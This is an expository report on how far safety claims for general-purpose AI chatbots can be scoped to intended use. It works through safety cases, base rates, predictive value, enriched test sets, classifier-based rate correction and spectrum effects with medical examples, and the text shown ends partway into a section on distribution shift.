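# Scoping safety claims to intended use for general-purpose AI models

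## Safety claims, safety cases and general-purpose models

A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long specified these conditions, such as which patients a drug is for and at what dose. Developers of general-purpose AI models face the same task, but their models answer questions on almost any subject from almost anyone, and tests cover only a small part of what people ask. One proposal, borrowed from medical regulation, is for developers to limit the safety claim to an intended use, state that use on a label, and monitor for problems after release. This is attractive because nobody can test everything, but it is difficult to apply because a chatbot answers questions outside its stated purpose as readily as those within it.

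### A test score and a sore throat

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft benchmark built from 304 consecutive, very difficult diagnostic cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine since 2017. A physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate language model reveals findings from the case file only on request, and another checks the answer against the published diagnosis. Microsoft's system, in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors, got 85.5% of the cases right in its most accurate configuration. Twenty-one physicians averaged about 20%, but they saw only the 56 most recent cases and worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

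One of the cases concerns a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat who was in the hospital with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs had not helped, and the questioning increasingly focuses on cancer.

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot late in the evening that a six-year-old has a sore throat and a fever, and asks whether it is serious. This is an ordinary question. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. About one in seven of the conversations on personal symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an aging parent, and symptom questions rose in the evening and at night. The child's illness is probably ordinary too. Viruses are the most common cause of sore throats at every age, according to the CDC, the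 US public health agency. Group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat, accounts for 20% to 30% of episodes in children and 5% to 15% in adults.

The 85.5% score supports a fairly narrow claim, that this system, in this configuration, reaches the right diagnosis in about 85 of every 100 published cases of this kind, provided that someone supplies accurate findings when it asks for them. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), made roughly that claim, although its title is much bolder. The announcement reported the score as a share of the journal's cases, said that the system needed further testing on everyday complaints, and noted that it was not approved for clinical use.

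The score does not show that the system will be right about 85% of sore throats. It might do better, since most sore throats are simple, but it might also frighten many parents whose children have a cold. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, because none of the benchmark's patients were healthy or had a benign complaint. A higher score from a newer model on the same 304 cases would not fill that gap. The parent also wants to know what to do tonight, but the benchmark graded diagnoses, not advice. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

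### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose researchers give a chatbot the details of 100 children with sore throats and ask whether each child is likely to have strep. Throat cultures then show that 20 of the children have it, which is at the low end of the CDC's range.

| | Child has strep | Child does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot flags strep | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Chatbot clears the child | 4 | 72 | 76 |
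| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the group that has the condition, here 20 children in 100. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags. The chatbot flagged 16 of the 20 children with strep, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test clears. The chatbot cleared 72 of the 80 children without strep, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. Of the 24 children the chatbot flagged, 16 had strep, or two in three.

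A parent who has just read "this looks like strep" needs the last of these figures. Makers seldom publish it, partly because it depends on the base rate and so differs between groups of users. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. This chatbot gave the right answer for 88 of 100 children, but a program that always answered "it's a virus" would have been right for 80 and missed every case of strep.

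In the same table for Microsoft's benchmark, every case would fall in the left column, "has something serious", and the right column would be empty. Nobody can compute a specificity from such a table, and every alarm would be correct, even from a system that raised one for every patient. Testers call a set like this enriched, meaning that rare or important cases are deliberately more common in it than in use. Enriched sets are useful because a hundred sore throats picked at random might not include a dangerous one, and a test on them would then not show whether a model can spot danger.

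### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own in the late 1980s. The aim was for the regulator to set a goal and for the company to show, in its own way, that it had met it, instead of following a list of design rules. Critics point out that there is little hard evidence that safety cases improve safety, which Habli and colleagues concede. They also note that a review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

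*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claim, argument and evidence. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that a chatbot is acceptably safe for adults who ask about a child's sore throat. The evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as the table above. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. This example needs a substantial argument, including reasons why the 100 children whose details researchers wrote up resemble the children whose parents type a hurried sentence at night, and why missing 4 of 20 strep cases is acceptable.

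The developer specifies what "in a given way" means. In older industries, this means stating a purpose and a place. The UK Defence Standard that Habli and colleagues quote calls for safety in "a specific application in a specific operating environment", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, starts from nearly the same wording. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also require every safety case to state its scope. But they note that a case for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, need not be limited to one use, and that the setting will often be wide release to many people who use the model however they like. The scope in their example specifies who can access the model (anyone with a free account) and which safeguards are running, but not what the model is used for.

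They can leave out the purpose because of the kind of harm they consider. In their sketch, they aim to show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million, by arguing that the model lacks the necessary abilities. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the user's intent hardly matters. But whether bad advice about a sore throat does harm depends on who is asking, about whom, and what they do next, so a claim about that kind of safety has to include some description of use.

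### The model and the product

A safety claim must also specify which system it covers. A general-purpose model performs many distinct tasks and can go into many products. The European Commission explains that the EU's AI Act defines it in much the same terms. Habli and colleagues stress that developers create such a model without explicitly considering the final system that will contain it. Users interact with the product, which consists of a model plus its instructions, tools, filters and interface.

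Microsoft's results show how much a model's performance can depend on the system around it. With a short plain prompt, OpenAI's o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases at an average simulated medical cost of $7,850 per case. When Microsoft's system had the same model simulate a panel of doctors, it solved 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184 when several panels worked in parallel. The headline figure comes from the parallel panels, but King and Nori describe that system as a research demonstration, so parents cannot consult it. A parent would use Copilot or another assistant with different instructions and tools, and would need evidence about that assistant.

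### The argument for scoping

This report also uses four terms from medical regulation. The intended use of a product is the purpose, users and conditions for which its maker offers it. The term in UK and EU law is "intended purpose", and regulators have their own tests for determining it. The label is all the material in which the maker states the intended use, including instructions, warnings and usage policies. Off-label use is the use of a lawfully supplied product for a purpose, user or condition outside its label. Postmarket surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's safety after release, with a duty to act on that evidence.

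The case for limiting a safety claim to intended use then runs as follows.

1. Test evidence supports a claim only for conditions like those tested.
2. A label can state those conditions.
3. Actual use stays within them.
4. Where use strays, surveillance notices and someone corrects the problem in time.

Therefore a claim limited to intended use can support broad release.

The argument uses a safety claim about a model's intended use to justify a wide release, so it depends on its premises about how people use the model and how well surveillance detects failures. Strength in one premise can make up for weakness in the other. If nearly everyone kept to the intended use, surveillance would have little other use to detect. If surveillance caught every failure within hours, a good deal of use outside the intended scope would be tolerable. The argument is seriously weakened only when such use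 is widespread and goes undetected.

For a scalpel, the premise about the label is the easiest to establish. "For cutting soft tissue in surgery" covers nearly all its uses, and the hospital that buys it employs surgeons. For a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, the easiest premise to establish is that use stays within the tested conditions, because the program accepts one kind of image and returns one kind of answer. A radiologist can still give it an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine, or from a patient younger than any in the tests, but can't use it to diagnose a rash. The other premises are manageable too. The developer can list the scanners and patient groups that matter, and the hospital keeps the X-rays and often learns later which patients had pneumonia.

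Even the modest premise that test evidence holds under conditions like those tested is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Lee and colleagues observe that classical safety cases relied on a fixed design and predictable behavior, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. The model's behavior also changes with the wording of a prompt, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may find that the supplier has updated it without notice. A rephrased question or an unannounced update might therefore take a user outside the tested conditions.

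An intended-use label is harder to write for a general-purpose model because the model wasn't built for a particular purpose. A label that covered only the tested uses would exclude most of what customers want, but a label such as "a helpful assistant" doesn't describe conditions that a tester could reproduce. Costa-Gomes and colleagues write that Copilot is not intended to replace professional medical advice. A reader learns from this what not to rely on Copilot for, but not which questions anyone has tested it on.

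A text box also doesn't restrict people to the intended use, as the program's input format does for the X-ray classifier. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March poll by the health research organization KFF in which 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Some people turn to chatbots to make their own diagnoses, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 3,488 US adults. Self-diagnosis is close to the use that a disclaimer about professional advice is meant to discourage.

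Surveillance of chatbots lacks data on outcomes. A chatbot's maker may hold a transcript, but it doesn't record what happened to the child after the conversation. In the Copilot study, software removed identifying details, a language model summarized each conversation, and no researcher read the originals. This protects users, but it also means researchers can count the questions about children's symptoms without learning which children turned out to be seriously ill. Some alleged failures surface in court instead. Tanatarova describes a lawsuit that a Florida man filed in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly led to his death after a pulmonary embolism. Once someone notices a fault, a chatbot's maker may well be able to correct it faster than a medical device manufacturer could, since the maker can change a hosted model for every user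 at once, while the manufacturer has to track down the units it has sold.

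## Base rates and what a test score means in use

The chatbot in the sore-throat example flagged 24 children, and 16 of them had strep. Suppose the same chatbot now sees 1,000 adults, of whom 50 have strep (the low end of the CDC's range for adults), and makes mistakes at the same rates as before. It flags 40 of the 50 adults with strep, or 80%, and 95 of the 950 without it, or 10%. So 40 of its 135 flags are right, or 30%, compared with 67% for the children. The chatbot's error rates are the same, but strep is rarer in adults, so a larger share of them can get a false alarm and a smaller share can get a correct flag.

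Error rates may also change when the users change, because the case mix changes. Holding error rates fixed shows how large an effect the base rate can have on its own.

### What a flag is worth

Write p for the base rate. Correct flags make up sensitivity × p of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). The positive predictive value is therefore

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

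This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence. For a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it gives these results per 100,000 cases.

| Base rate | Cases with the condition | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
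| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The same rule is quicker to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case has the condition by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 19 for this test. Even odds become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. A developer can measure the multiplier before release, but the starting odds depend on who uses the product and have to come from usage data.

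When a condition is rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising this test's sensitivity from 95% to 100% lifts the predictive value from 1.9% to 2.0%. Raising its specificity to 99.9% instead lifts the predictive value to 49%.

Many of the dangers that worry chatbot makers are at least this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A footnote compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, only about one in 530 people flagged would have the disease.

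Real classifiers often have better specificity than that. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens text for scams and other harms, found that the service caught 88.6% of harmful English cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, about 6% of the messages it flagged would be harmful.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured a predictive value in use, in conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker. Clinicians read 600 conversations randomly chosen from 20,000 and found 6 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, a base rate of 1%. A language model that screens the conversations had flagged all 6, along with 5 others. Its specificity was 99.2%, yet only 6 of its 11 flags were right. If one in 1,000 conversations on a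 general chatbot involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, the same error rates would make about 11% of flags right.

A low predictive value is sometimes acceptable. Stamatis and colleagues set their screening model to accept more false alarms because clinicians checked its flags, and wasting a minute of a clinician's time is less harmful than missing a crisis. A parent who reads "this could be serious, go to the hospital" has no clinician to check the warning first. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one, so a safety claim about a warning needs the predictive value as well as the error rates.

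### Accuracy as a weighted average

Overall accuracy also moves with the base rate:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

In the strep example, accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90%, or 88%. When p is very small, sensitivity has almost no effect on accuracy. A program that never flags anything, like the one that always answered "it's a virus", has an accuracy of 1 − p, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out. At a base rate of 0.1%, that program is 99.9% accurate, while the test in the table, which finds 95 of every 100 dangerous cases, is only 95% accurate.

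The weighting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and another has 70% and 99%. On a test set that is half dangerous cases, the first model is more accurate, at 92.5% compared with 84.5%. Where 1% of cases are dangerous, the second is more accurate, at 98.7% compared with 90.1%, although it misses six times as many dangerous cases. A buyer who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell which model is safer for a given group of people.

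### Enriched test sets and how to convert their results

Enriching a test set saves a lot of reading. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in danger, someone would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 60 that do.

Andreassen, Mortensen and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, faced this problem when they tested EagleEye, a program that looks for precancerous changes in cervical tissue. Most biopsies from Norway's screening program are normal or show only mild changes, and one glandular type of lesion is very rare. The researchers therefore chose 99 biopsies by diagnosis: 19 normal, 20 with mild changes and 60 with lesions serious enough to affect treatment, including 20 of the rare type. Judged against the original pathologist's diagnosis, EagleEye caught 56 of the 60 serious cases (93.3%) and cleared 28 of the other 39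 (71.8%).

Adding extra serious biopsies to a study is a legitimate way to measure sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is calculated only from cases with the condition and specificity only from cases without it, so the extra biopsies make the sensitivity estimate more precise without biasing it, as long as they resemble those the program will be used on. But predictive value and accuracy are calculated from both groups, so they depend on the share of serious cases. In the study, 56 of EagleEye's 67 flags were right, or 83.6%. Andreassen and colleagues warn that this figure would be lower if only 5% to 10% of biopsies had serious lesions, and Bayes' rule gives a range of 15% to 27%. If 5% had serious lesions, accuracy would fall from 85% to 73%, while a program that cleared every biopsy would be 95% accurate.

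The conversion requires the sensitivity, the specificity and an estimate of the base rate in use. If a maker publishes only a blended accuracy, readers can't recover the sensitivity and specificity from it, because many different pairs produce the same blend. Data on how people use a product can provide an estimate of the base rate.

Enrichment also makes specificity harder to estimate, because specificity is measured on ordinary cases and an enriched set has few of them. Specificity matters most when the condition is rare. With only 39 ordinary biopsies, the 95% interval for EagleEye's specificity runs from 55% to 85%. At a base rate of 5%, that range alone puts the predictive value anywhere from about 10% to 25%. An evaluator with a limited budget might do better to add a few hundred ordinary cases, which are cheap to find, than another 20 rare ones.

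The same conversion applies outside medicine. In *LLM-AR*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write rules that predict which startup founders will succeed. On founders held out from training, 59.5% of the predicted successes were real, and the system found 8.7% of all successes. Of the 6,000 US founders in their data, 10% had succeeded, but they put the real rate for idea-stage startups at about 1.9%. They list this "prevalence shift" among their limitations and advise caution about real-world performance.

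By Bayes' rule, a predictive value of 59.5% at a base rate of 10% means that a positive prediction multiplies the odds of success by about 13. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same multiplier gives a predictive value of about 20%. That is still ten times better than picking at random, but four out of five investments would not succeed. To compare these results with human investors, Chen and colleagues scaled the investors' real-world results up in proportion to the base rate. This is only a rough guide, because any investor who was right more than 19% of the time would score over 100% on the enriched data. Even 20% may be too high, because the data include only founders whose companies raised or sold for more than $500 million and founders who raised under $4 million. The companies in between are presumably harder to classify.

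Scores on some test sets can't be converted into failure rates in use. OpenAI's 2025 post reports that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The company had chosen these conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a document published with a model to describe its safety tests, OpenAI says it built a similar set around cases its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Such a set overrepresents conversations that models handle badly, as well as dangerous ones. To estimate the failure rate in use, an evaluator would have to know how likely each kind of conversation was to enter the set. Hard sets are good for comparing successive versions of a model, which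 is what OpenAI mainly uses them for.

The alternative is to test on something close to real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports results on hard prompts and, separately, estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample that resembles everyday traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, describes how to do this before a model is released. Researchers take recent conversations, replace the old model's reply with one from the new model, and count the failures. In a study of GPT-5.4, the paper looked at types of failure whose rate in use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while forecasts from challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The method is weakest when the model acts through tools, because a replay has to imitate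 the files and services that the tools use.

### Counting rare dangers with an imperfect classifier

All these conversions need a base rate, and for chatbots the usual way to get one is to run a classifier over millions of conversations and count the flags. But the count includes false alarms and omits missed cases. If r is the true rate, then

flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

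Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% flags 1.2% of conversations. The true rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.21%, so the raw 1.2% overstates it more than fivefold. In a million conversations, the classifier raises 12,000 flags, of which about 2,000 are correct and 10,000 are false alarms.

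*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. The researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a smaller calibration set labeled by people. They show that the correction stays valid even if the base rate differs between the calibration set and the conversations of interest, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore calibrate a classifier on an enriched set and use it on ordinary traffic.

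For rare dangers, though, the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity in the example were 98.9% instead of 99%, the true rate would be 0.11%, about half as high. At 98.8% it would be zero. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure a specificity near 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point. If the flagged share is lower than the classifier's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers were similar, sets the estimate to zero in such cases. OpenAI concedes in its post that small measurement differences can significantly change its estimates of rare mental health emergencies. The post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the system behind them, so outsiders can't check how much of the 0.07% is false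 alarms.

The smaller the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, the more it magnifies any error in the calibration, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. This matters most when a developer calibrates a judge on one model's answers and reuses the figures for another's. On biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge had a denominator of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and that sharing the calibration could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A company takes the same risk if it checks its classifier on last year's chatbot and then runs it on this year's.

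If a test misses every defect, its score cannot be corrected. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate's sensitivity to these defects was zero, so the formula's denominator is zero and its result is undefined. A language model had described many of the defects in notes, but the developers had set the gate to fail only when the chatbot stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule.

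When a danger is rare, it may be better to skip the correction and have people read a random sample of conversations. Lee and colleagues give a formula for comparing the two approaches with the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the corrected classifier gives a more precise estimate only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Below about 6%, reading a random sample is more precise, although the sample must be large enough to contain some cases.

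It is better still to have people both check the flagged conversations, which removes the false alarms, and read a random sample of the rest, which shows how much the classifier missed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends using its own classifier only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review, because of its false positives. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) is a useful example of sampling the rest. Reviewers read 4,800 conversations that a language model had labeled non-toxic and that a second check had not flagged. Four were toxic, or 0.083%, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%. The paper calls this a false-negative rate, but it is the share of cleared conversations that were toxic. The share of toxic conversations that the model missed could be much larger. At 0.083%, 120,000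 cleared conversations would include about 100 toxic ones, which would be about 1% of all toxic conversations if the model caught 10,000 others, but two-thirds if it caught 50.

Classifier errors do similar damage when a language model writes the answer key for a test. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated a common shortcut in radiology, where a language model reads old reports and labels each scan as diseased or healthy, and researchers then score a diagnostic program against those labels. Take 10,000 scans, 1,000 of them diseased, and a diagnostic program that is always right. If the labeler catches every diseased scan but has a specificity of 90%, it also marks 900 healthy scans as diseased. The perfect program flags 1,000 of the 1,900 scans with a "diseased" label, so its measured sensitivity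 is 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to a specificity of 95%, but its results section gives 90%, and the arithmetic agrees. At 95% the measured sensitivity would be 69%.)

The distortion is larger for rarer diseases. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a labeler with 99% specificity would make a perfect program appear to miss 91% of cases. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that labeling instructions for rare findings should prioritize specificity. Their main simulations treat the labeler's mistakes as unrelated to the program's. If both are language models that make mistakes on the same phrasing, shared mistakes count as agreement, and the program can look better than it is.

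### When a test finds no failures

Sometimes a developer runs thousands of tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean independent tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may well be zero, but a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. At a million uses a day, that system would fail about 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million clean tests.

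The tests must be independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers, but they reveal little about how the model would answer a thirty-first question. The tests also have to resemble actual use, and the grader has to catch the failures. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges in its change log that the absence of observed failures in the model's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

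The rule applies to false alarms too. SITO found no false alarms for some types of scam. If a classifier wrongly flags none of 100 harmless messages, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. If it also catches 90% of harmful messages, and one message in 1,000 is harmful, as few as 3% of its flags might be right.

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how many conversations gave the model a chance to fail. Clinicians found 6 at-risk conversations in their random sample of 600, and Ash had pointed the user to crisis resources in all 6. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three to the whole sample and put the upper limit on failures at 3/600, or 0.5% of conversations. But Ash could not have failed in this way in the other 594 conversations, and a chatbot that ignored every person at risk would have failed in only 1% of the sample.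 With no failures in 6 at-risk conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate among people at risk is about 39%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 at-risk conversations without a failure, and at a base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find them.

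## Case mix and why error rates themselves change

Correcting for the base rate is not enough if a test's error rates also differ between groups of people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives an invented example. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms. In a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopedic clinic, the test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, so Bayes' rule gives a positive predictive value of 78%. In another study, in the general population, 10% also had an infection, but the test had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a positive predictive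 value of 50%.

Both calculations use the right base rate. The 78% is too high because infections that bring people to a hospital clinic are easier to detect than those a family doctor sees, and because infection is easier to rule out in people with bad knees than in people with a virus. Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the condition, and specificity is an average over everyone who doesn't. Either average can change when the mix of patients in its group changes, even if the test is as accurate as before for each kind of patient.

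### The spectrum effect

David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how a diagnostic test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with conditions that doctors define by a threshold, such as diabetes, defined as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement has some error. A person whose true level is 7.2 can easily get a reading of 6.9, but a person at 12 almost never will. Sensitivity therefore depends on what share of people with diabetes are close to the threshold. When the researchers simulated populations with lower and lower average levels, fewer people had the disease and most of those who did were only just over the threshold, so sensitivity fell. Specificity rose because most healthy people were well below the threshold. Sensitivity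 and specificity each changed by about 30% over the simulated range.

A test can have different error rates in two populations with the same base rate. In two simulated populations, 20% of people in each had the disease, but the test's sensitivity was 85% in one and 98% in the other. The population with 98% sensitivity had two well-separated groups, the clearly ill and the clearly well. A study can produce the same pattern by taking its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community. A pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are obviously pregnant, than in a town that includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

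Many researchers call this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, add that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group.

The size of the effect varies considerably. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Pavlou and colleagues describe a larger effect in ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that selected patients less strictly reported 100% sensitivity and 92% to 100% specificity,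 possibly because they left out complicated patients and ambiguous scans. The operators' skill may also have differed.

### MRI for ruptured breast implants

Pavlou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, led by their co-author Jae Song, of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants. They report that diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. This can't mean accuracy in the ordinary sense, since a 14-fold rise would have to start from 7% or less. The figure compares diagnostic odds ratios:

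diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity has an odds ratio of 81. Dividing that by 14 gives about 5.8, the odds ratio of a test with 71% sensitivity and specificity. That is a serious decline, but much smaller than "14 times" suggests. In a press release, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons described MRI as "14 times more likely" to detect problems in women with symptoms. If that were true, and MRI found 90% of ruptures in those women, it would find only about 6% in women without symptoms.

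The size of the difference also depends on the comparison group. The odds ratio in studies of women with symptoms was only twice as high as in studies that included women both with and without symptoms. On the same scale, that is a drop from 90% in the first group to about 86% in the second. The meta-analysis covered only 21 studies of MRI or ultrasound, so each group was probably small and both ratios are probably imprecise.

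### Reweighting by kind of case

Suppose a model looks for a serious illness in written descriptions of patients, and its developer has sorted the cases into three kinds.

| Kind of case | Share the model catches | Share of test cases | Share of cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 98% | 50% | 15% |
| Moderate | 85% | 40% | 35% |
| Early or atypical | 50% | 10% | 50% |

On the test set, sensitivity is 0.50 × 98% + 0.40 × 85% + 0.10 × 50%, or 88%. In use, it is 0.15 × 98% + 0.35 × 85% + 0.50 × 50%, or 69%. The model misses 31 of every 100 ill people instead of 12, although its sensitivity to each kind of case is the same.

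The 69% is also the corrected estimate. Statisticians call each kind of case a stratum. The tester measures sensitivity separately in each stratum and then averages the results, using the shares in use as weights:

sensitivity in use = sum over strata of (share of cases in use × sensitivity in that stratum)

The same method works for specificity, with strata made up of people who don't have the condition. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) reports that software for reading chest X-rays may raise more false alarms for people who have had tuberculosis or have chronic lung disease. Its specificity would then depend partly on how many of them come for screening. If a developer publishes the rate for each stratum, every clinic can work out its own average.

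Reweighting can't supply results for a stratum with no test cases. If the test set had no early or atypical cases, the tester would know the model's performance on only half of the cases in use. Overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 44%, if the model missed all the early and atypical cases, to 94%, if it caught them all. Nguyen and colleagues describe a real example. The World Health Organization recommends tuberculosis software only for people aged 15 and over, because there is too little evidence on children, whose disease often looks different on an X-ray. Giving more weight to the youngest adults would not show how well the software works on children.

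Reweighting also fails to correct for differences that nobody recorded. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. A researcher who sorted patients by age and sex could easily miss this. In the worked example, suppose the model catches 70% of early cases when a doctor writes the description and 30% when a parent does. A test set with equal numbers of each gives the 50% in the table. If parents write 90% of the descriptions in use, the model catches only 34% of early cases, and overall sensitivity is 61%. For a chatbot, a great many features might matter, including the user's spelling, the language and whether the parent remembers to mention the fever.

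The estimate also becomes unreliable when a few cases carry much of the weight. With 100 test cases in the proportions above, the 88% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. After reweighting, the 10 early cases count for half of the result, and the 69% has a margin of about 16 points. A tester who knew the mix in advance could cut that margin to about 8 points by choosing about 5 textbook, 32 moderate and 63 early cases instead.

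A narrow test can also make a model look worse than it is. If 70% of the test cases were early, 20% moderate and 10% textbook, the same model would score 62%, but it would catch 88% of cases in a clinic whose patients matched the original test mix. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a diabetes screening test will show lower specificity if doctors first try it on people with symptoms or risk factors, because more of the healthy people in that group are near the threshold.

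Treating the score on a hard test as a minimum is safe only if the easier cases are easier for the model too, and a test made up of hard cases can't show whether they are.

### Changes in the base rate, the inputs and the right answer

Whether reweighting can correct a test result depends on what has changed since the test. Machine-learning researchers distinguish three kinds of change, which often occur together.

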